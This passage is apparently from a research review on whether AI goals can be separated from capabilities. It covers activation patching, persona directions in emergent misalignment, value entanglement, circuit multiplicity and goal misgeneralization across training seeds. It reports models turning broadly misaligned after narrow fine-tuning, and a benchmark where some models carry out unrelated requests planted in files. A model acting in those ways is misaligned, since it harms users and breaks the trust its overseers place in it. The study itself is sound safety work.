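The researchers used *activation patching*, which copies internal activity from one run into another, to test whether the blurred map controlled the model's actions. They copied activity from runs in which the goal or the agent was on a different square. Patching a single layer at the positions where the probes had worked had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers patched every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the model gave its move. The researchers describe these experiments as preliminary.

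*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives a starker example. A probe used the last few words of an agent's reasoning to estimate how settled the agent's choice of action was. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.77 with the true values, while a baseline that used only the length of the reasoning reached 0.64. The researchers then tried to steer the agent by adding to its activity a direction associated with a particular action. At a representative strength, the agent switched to the intended action in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as with a random direction of the same size.

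A probe can succeed where steering fails because the probe may be detecting a by-product of the process that drives the network's behavior, and changing a by-product does not change that process.

An edit can also change a network's behaviour without directing it toward a different goal. In *ManipScope* (2026), a set of tests for robots that follow instructions, researchers replaced part of a robot's internal activity with activity from a run with a different instruction. The robot's commands changed, but the researchers could not establish that the new commands served the other instruction's target. They recommend measuring the direction of the change, since almost any interference with a network will change what it does.

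### Distinct directions and separate functions

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start to praise dictators. The model seems to keep most of its skills while its aims change, so emergent misalignment is a natural place to look for a goal that is separable from those skills.

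Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether a misaligned persona could be separated from the ability to depict bad characters, which a novelist's assistant needs. Nadaf used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same text under two prompts, one describing the speaker as a misaligned assistant and the other as an aligned one, and the difference in its activity gave a direction for the persona. Nadaf found the directions for depiction by comparing requests to quote a villain with requests to quote a neutral character. After Nadaf subtracted the part of the persona direction that it shared with the depiction directions, about 99 per cent of the persona direction remained at each of the three layers tested.

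The two therefore looked almost completely distinct. Nadaf next edited the model's weights so that those layers could no longer write along the remaining persona direction, then measured two scores. One compared the log-probabilities of misaligned and aligned answers, and the other measured the ability to depict bad characters. If the functions were separate, the misalignment score should have fallen much further than the depiction score, but it fell by 0.23 and the depiction score fell by 0.46. The misalignment fall minus the depiction fall was −0.23, with an interval from −0.84 to 0.35, so it is unclear which function suffered more. There was no sign that the edit selectively removed misalignment.

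When Nadaf removed the main direction for depiction, the depiction score fell by 0.80 and the misalignment score by only 0.05, so the scores were sensitive enough to register a removal. Nadaf could damage depiction with little effect on misalignment, but not the reverse.

Two functions can be entangled even when the directions they use are perpendicular, as an invented example shows. Suppose a measures how malicious the speaker is and b measures how strongly the text calls for a quotation. The model's tendency to give bad advice equals a, and its ability to voice a villain equals a × b. The axes for a and b are perpendicular. Setting b to zero removes only the villain's voice, but setting a to zero removes both functions, because both use a. Whether two functions can be separated depends on how later layers use the stored information, and the angle between two directions describes only how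 the network stores it.

Near-perpendicular directions are also very common. The model's activity at each layer is a list of 5,120 numbers, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.014, where 0 means exactly perpendicular. Almost any two unrelated directions would look distinct by this standard.

Nadaf had more success with a related set of directions, found by comparing reckless and cautious speakers. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent of answers to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. When Nadaf added the directions to the original model, up to 45.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned, and nearly all of its answers were still coherent. This is good evidence that the directions help cause the behaviour.

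The blocking result is weaker evidence of a separable goal. The blocked model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour in its training examples, and Nadaf did not test its general capabilities or its ability to play a character. As Nadaf acknowledges, the block might have removed the capacity to represent a bad character rather than a tendency to be one. When the weights were edited afterwards, the same amount of added activity still brought the misalignment back, and about 97 per cent of the persona direction had re-formed in the space the edit was supposed to have cleared. All these results come from one model.

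How separable a network's functions are may depend on training. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found that the mechanism behind harmful output is partly separable from benign capabilities, and that the separation grows with alignment training and with scale. Producing harmful output is not the same as having a harmful goal, but the finding is a reason not to treat separability as fixed, because developers may be able to increase it.

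### Entangled values

If a system's goal refers to its concept of what is good, it matters whether that concept is distinct from related ones. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models keep moral, grammatical and economic value apart. They wrote 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very wrong to very good, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. Another set used the same actions but placed an object in the background at one of four price levels, such as a cheap or an expensive watch. Moral value was therefore unrelated to grammar in one set and to price in the other. People made the distinction easily, and their ratings of morality and grammar had a correlation of only 0.05.

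Many models had trouble rating other properties of a sentence separately from its morality. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.77 to a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to a correct sentence about paying for clean water. The next table shows how closely some models' ratings correlated with the moral value of the sentence and with the property they were supposed to rate. A model with no entanglement would have correlations near 0 in the columns for morality.

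| Model | Grammar rating with morality | Grammar rating with grammar | Economic rating with morality | Economic rating with price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Moral content distorted the models' ratings of grammar and price, but their moral ratings closely matched human ones and hardly changed with grammar or price. Larger models were not consistently better, and the entanglement was present both before and after instruction tuning. Cho and colleagues suspect that part of the cause is the word "good", which people use for deeds, sentences and objects.

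Cho and colleagues also found a direction for moral value in three models' activity and reversed each model's position along it. In Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the correlation between economic ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. The model must therefore have had better information about prices than its ratings showed, and moral information was interfering with it. Reversing the direction did not affect ratings of unrelated properties such as the size of animals. Removing the direction instead had no reliable effect, and they could not explain why.

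These ratings do not show what goals a model has. But if training attached a goal to one of these concepts of value, the goal might be entangled with the others too. A system meant to maximize economic value could then count moral content as part of that value, and editing its moral concept could also change its economic choices.

### Whether a network has one explanation

A researcher who finds a part that looks like a goal also needs to know whether a different part would have passed the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this in networks small enough to check huge numbers of possible explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

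The researchers looked for *circuits*, parts of a network that can do its job alone, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 interpretations consistent with its activity, or about 45,500 in total. They also started with two possible algorithms for XOR and searched for places where the network might carry them out. To match, changing a step in the algorithm had to have the same effect as changing the corresponding neurons. Even with this requirement, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

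As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. Preferring the simplest interpretation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models might behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why.

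In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for the same problem in three language models with between one and two billion parameters. Some questions required two steps. To answer "Scar", for instance, a model first had to identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a run in which the model only had to name the main character. Across the three models, this made the intermediate answer more likely than the correct one in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never did.

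Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change the preferred answer. If a group had held a goal, a researcher could have found it in either subset and wrongly concluded that the other was irrelevant.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows why removing part of a network can be a misleading way to learn what that part does. In a small model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while doing the same to random neurons made almost no difference. Yet the 12 neurons had nearly the same values for every question, and swapping in values from other questions had almost no effect. The model needed these neurons to be active, but there was no sign that they held the answer. Similarly, if removing a part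 stops a system from pursuing a goal, the system might need that part to pursue any goal.

Méloux and colleagues point out that one could accept any explanation that predicts what a network will do and how to change it. As with rival reward functions, this works only if the explanations agree on the cases that matter. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which builds on their result, reports that the alternative circuits it examined were not functionally interchangeable.

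### What would count as finding a goal

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes an early attempt to redirect a network by editing its internal activity. The researchers identified 11 channels, or grids of this activity, that seemed to track the position of the cheese in a maze, and edited them to send the network to squares of their choice. They measured success with a score based on the probability that the network would take the path to the chosen square. On 13-by-13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese worked better than either, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

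The edits go further than reading a destination from the network, because they redirected its behaviour while leaving it able to navigate. However, the edited channels tracked where the cheese was, so the edits may have given the network a false position for the cheese without changing its preference for cheese.

The maze with the cheese and the dish allows a stricter test. Researchers would train a mouse that reliably goes to the cheese when the two are apart, and look for internal activity that shows which object it is heading for. They would then edit that activity so that the mouse goes to the dish instead. Probes should still find both objects in their true positions, which would show that the edit had not just swapped their positions in the network's representation of the maze. The mouse's paths to the dish should also be about as short as its earlier paths to the cheese, including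 in mazes not used to design the edit.

If the mouse wandered after the edit, it would have lost some of its skill, and if it took a different route without reaching the dish, it would not have acquired the new goal. Going to the dish efficiently would be good evidence that something in the network works as a goal slot, at least for those two objects. The exact content of the goal could still be uncertain because, as Rajcic and Søgaard note, a mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow. The researchers would therefore also have to try yellow objects that are not cheese.

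The equivalent experiment in a language model would change an aim that came from training rather than the prompt, then check that the model's knowledge and planning were intact. None of these experiments did that. A failed attempt would be hard to interpret, because a goal spread across many layers could persist after edits to any one of them, as the blurred map in GPT-OSS-20B did.

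## Whether goals vary when capabilities are held fixed

Researchers can also test whether training leaves a goal open by repeating the training, without looking inside the network. If training determines capabilities but doesn't favor any goal, equally capable systems from the same training should behave differently from one another in situations that training did not cover. Some mice would go to the cheese and others to the dish, by chance. If a bias determines the goal, the systems should follow a pattern that someone who knew the bias could predict. The pattern may still be a bad one, as it was in the model with two weights.

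### Two early results

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that learned to play a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it ran to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. They report that this behaviour was consistent across random seeds.

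To find out what the agent was heading for, the researchers let it pass through the wall at the end of the level. It did so all 114 times it reached the wall. But the estimate from the agent's critic, the component that predicts future reward, was highest just before the wall. Two parts of one agent, trained on the same reward, had therefore generalized differently, which makes it harder to say that the agent had a single goal.

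Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that if the coin could be anywhere in the last fifth of a level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere. A rule drawn at random from all those that fit those levels would almost never produce such an agent. A little variation wasn't enough in the maze where the cheese began in the upper right corner, however. There the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear over a fairly large region.

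An early study, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), found more variation. It fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. Their accuracy on new examples of the same kind ranged only from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent.

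McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on examples designed to make shortcuts fail. Accuracy was reasonably consistent across copies in five of the six categories, but in the sixth it ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. That category contains pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. A model gets all of these pairs wrong if it labels a sentence as implied whenever its words all appear in the other sentence, a shortcut that often works on ordinary examples.

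According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the 100 models fall into two groups in separate regions of parameter space, one relying on grammar and the other on the shortcut. The models therefore varied mostly between two solutions. They also varied in how well they understood sentences, which is a capability, so this is only an analogy for variation in goals.

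### A hundred agents that differ only in their seed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) ran a more direct test in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They began with a result from the study of the coin agent, where an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. They noticed that shrinking the images for the network had made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They removed this difference, simplified the mazes and trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the seed, which also determined the training mazes.

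Capability was measured by how quickly an agent reached either object. Trained agents took about 4 steps on average, and random agents took 96. Preference was the share of 1,000 test mazes in which the agent reached a given object first. A share of 80 per cent counted as a full preference, because agents heading for one object cross the other by accident about 20 per cent of the time.

Most agents stayed capable and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. When the researchers used a green line instead, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem, and most in both groups were still capable. The same training had produced agents with similar skill but different preferences, as the hypothesis of indifference predicts.

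The format of the images explains much of the disagreement. The network receives separate grids for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using either the red or the green grid, and it earns the same reward either way. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents using the red grid later prefer the yellow gem to a green line, while those using the green grid prefer the line. They found that, in mazes with black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for 56 per cent of the variance in its choice between a red line and the yellow gem.

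So chance affected what the agents pursued, but largely by selecting among a few options that the image format had made about equally easy. The agents also may not have differed in their goals. An agent that ignores green lines because it relies on the red grid may be partly blind to them, which is a lack of capability.

The researchers also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If one in 512 runs produces such an agent, a developer who trained ten agents would have about a 2 per cent chance of seeing one.

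### Predicting preferences from training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether an agent's training history predicts what it will pursue in new situations. Their agents saw images of 8-by-8 mazes and earned a reward for reaching a particular object. The object was a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring, which gives 12 possible goals.

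They trained one agent for each goal, then trained copies of each agent further on one of eight red or black goals. This produced another 96 agents, for a total of 108 in the main analysis. To develop their predictive method, they added 190 agents that had trained with an irrelevant object in the maze, bringing the total to 298. They tested every agent on pairs of objects, with 100 runs for each pair, and recorded which object it reached first. The tests included a new colour and two new shapes, so there were 24 objects and 276 pairs.

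Training gave no reward for choosing consistently between unfamiliar objects. An agent could have preferred a green ring to a blue circle, the circle to a red plus, and the plus to the green ring. To see whether the choices were coherent, Brown and Young gave each object a score V, as in chess ratings. The probability that an agent chooses object A over object B is then

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−(V<sub>A</sub> − V<sub>B</sub>)/400</sup>).

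If one object's score is 400 points higher than another's, the agent should choose it 91 per cent of the time. Each agent's 24 scores have to account for its choices in all 276 pairs. When Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, the scores predicted the preferred object in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties. A single ranking therefore described most of an agent's choices in situations it had never met. The choices were more orderly than one would expect if training had left each one to chance, though this does not show that the network contains a ranking.

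The rankings also had a common structure. Shape generally counted for more than colour, crosses had the strongest influence, and black, the colour of the walls, had the weakest. The agents with the yellow gem had mostly chosen by colour, so neither result shows that neural networks in general prefer shape or colour.

Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds. If both goals were red, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for red, and the agent valued the new shape much less than it would have without the first stage.

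### How the predictive method works

Brown and Young call their method *latent policy gradients*. The real network has 4.8 million parameters. The method replaces them with a list w of ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates training on those numbers alone. The value of an object is

v = φ · Sw,

where φ lists the object's features. The table S determines how quickly each feature gains value and how training on one feature affects the others. In a maze with one object, the agent reaches it with probability e<sup>v</sup>/(1 + e<sup>v</sup>).

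Simulated training raises the value of the rewarded object towards 1/τ, where τ is a constant that allows for agents reaching their goals imperfectly. Each update changes w in the direction S<sup>T</sup>φ, so the increase is spread across the rewarded object's features, with more going to the stronger ones, as in the model with two weights.

The next table shows the method applied to two goals, using Brown and Young's fitted values for S and τ. For simplicity, all ten numbers start at zero, rather than at their fitted value of −0.37, and each stage continues until the object's value reaches 1/τ, which is 1.43.

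| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

An agent trained only on the red cross values crosses more than red, while one trained only on the red diamond values red more than diamonds. Brown and Young observed the same difference in the real agents. After training on the red diamond, the simulated agent already values a red cross at 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. The second stage only has to add 0.83, so the cross ends up with a value of 0.36 instead of 0.97. The diamond keeps nearly all of its value because the second stage doesn't penalize it.

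The method uses the same 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. It predicted an agent's preferred object from its training history alone in 87.7 per cent of clear cases when it treated reaching neither object as a third outcome, and in 79.0 per cent when it left that outcome out. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also worked fairly well on agents with two. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages was almost as accurate overall, so order explains only a small part of the variation.

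Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, so they could not measure how much agents with the same training would differ. They argue that the many similar training histories play a similar role to repeated runs. The accuracy of their method also indirectly limits how much chance could have mattered, because training would not predict preferences well if the seed determined most of them. The average prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for guessing all outcomes equally often. Fitting the value of each feature directly to each agent's own choices reduced the error only to 0.125. The seed might therefore have had little effect on how much these agents valued each feature. The seed could matter more where two features are equally easy to learn, like the red and green grids.

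### Equally capable language models

Recent comparisons of language models also find that capability and pursuit of the user's aim can vary separately. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) adapted 89 computing tasks by moving a necessary detail from the user's instructions to somewhere the model was likely to look, such as a comment in a file, and placing an unrelated request next to it. The model had to use the detail and ignore the request.

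Their score for *task alignment* multiplies the success rate after seeing the detail by the share of unrelated requests that the model did not carry out. On the original tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were almost equally capable, with success rates of 73 and 70 per cent. Their task alignment was very different:

- GPT-5.5: 0.85 × 0.27 = 0.23
- Claude Opus 4.7: 0.77 × 0.94 = 0.72

GPT-5.5 was better at using the missing detail, but it often did the unrelated chore as well.

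*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could work out what a user wanted from a vague request, such as "I need something to keep him busy". All 14 models scored between 81 and 88 per cent on a shopping task with full instructions. When the requests were vague, the models could ask questions before ranking 15 possible products. Their scores then ranged from 0.28 to 0.81, where 1 means the right product always came first. On two other sets of tasks, where the models' capabilities differed more, 39 per cent of the variation between models was independent of capability.

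But a low score does not mean that a model was pursuing a different goal, because finding out what someone wants is itself a skill. When the models read conversations in which a human had asked the questions, their median rate of picking the right product rose from about 25 to 49.5 per cent. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness was in communicating with the user.

Differences between models are also weaker evidence than differences between repeated runs of the same training. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 come from different companies, which used different data and may have trained them to treat instructions in files differently. The comparison shows that two kinds of training can produce similar capabilities and different behaviour. To show that one kind of training does not determine the behaviour, a researcher would have to repeat that training and get different behaviour.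 Mavali and colleagues tested each model three times, but this measures how much a finished model varies, not what would happen if its developer trained it again.

Some evidence comes from repeated training, mostly on small models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five runs for each combination of model and data. Harmfulness rose in every combination, and in the most extreme case the final score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. The direction of the change was therefore more consistent than its size.

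*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the word predictions of language models trained from different seeds. The predictions of larger models diverged across seeds and then became more alike late in training, while those of the smallest models never reconverged. If goals behaved the same way, they would vary less between runs of larger models, but the study did not test goals. Agreement between runs, like statistical identifiability, would not show that the models had learned what their developers intended.

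### Why narrow training has broad effects

Emergent misalignment raises the same question in language models. Examples of bad medical advice are equally consistent with "give bad advice about medicine" and "give bad advice about everything". Models trained on them often learn something closer to the broad rule, and researchers disagree about why.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrower solution by varying how the learning rate rose and fell while training one model on one set of risky financial advice. None of the 29 schedules they list fitted the examples as well as another schedule while leaving the model clearly better behaved elsewhere. They also cite Soligo and others, who found that training reached the broad solution more easily than the narrow one. Both results suggest a bias towards the broad solution, though 29 schedules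 on one model cannot show that no narrow solution exists.

The effect varies between models and between seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code, each with two seeds, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three did so with only one. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference on a ten-point scale was 0.99 with one seed and 2.06 with the other, and only the larger was statistically significant. The differences they list for these five models were all in the same direction, so here too the seed seems to have affected the size of the change more than its direction.

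Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the broad change came late. By the last checkpoint before it became significant, the affected models had learned, on average, 93 per cent of the narrow skill, so developers could often keep most of the skill and avoid the broad change by stopping training early. This is evidence that training on the same examples can change a capability and a wider disposition at different times.

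One explanation for the breadth is that training strengthens a general bad character, as the experiments with Nadaf's persona direction might suggest. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends much more on the training data. Before any harmful training, they measured how far the model's internal activity for each test prompt was from its average activity for the training prompts. Prompts closer to that average tended to get worse answers after training. The average correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. This probably overstates how well the distance predicts a single answer, because they averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the layer that gave the best result.

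Rewriting training examples to change their format but not their content, for instance by turning medical advice into computer code, reduced misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. A model simply told to act as an evil character showed no relation between distance and bad answers. If harmful training had given the other models a single new goal, one would expect that goal to affect distant prompts more evenly. The results look more like ordinary generalization, in which a model extends what it has learned to similar cases.

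Even the length of the training answers can matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but much of this effect came from a difference in length between the good and bad answers. After the researchers removed that difference, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says that the reason for the broad effect is still contested and that existing studies do not allow researchers to test the rival explanations against one another.
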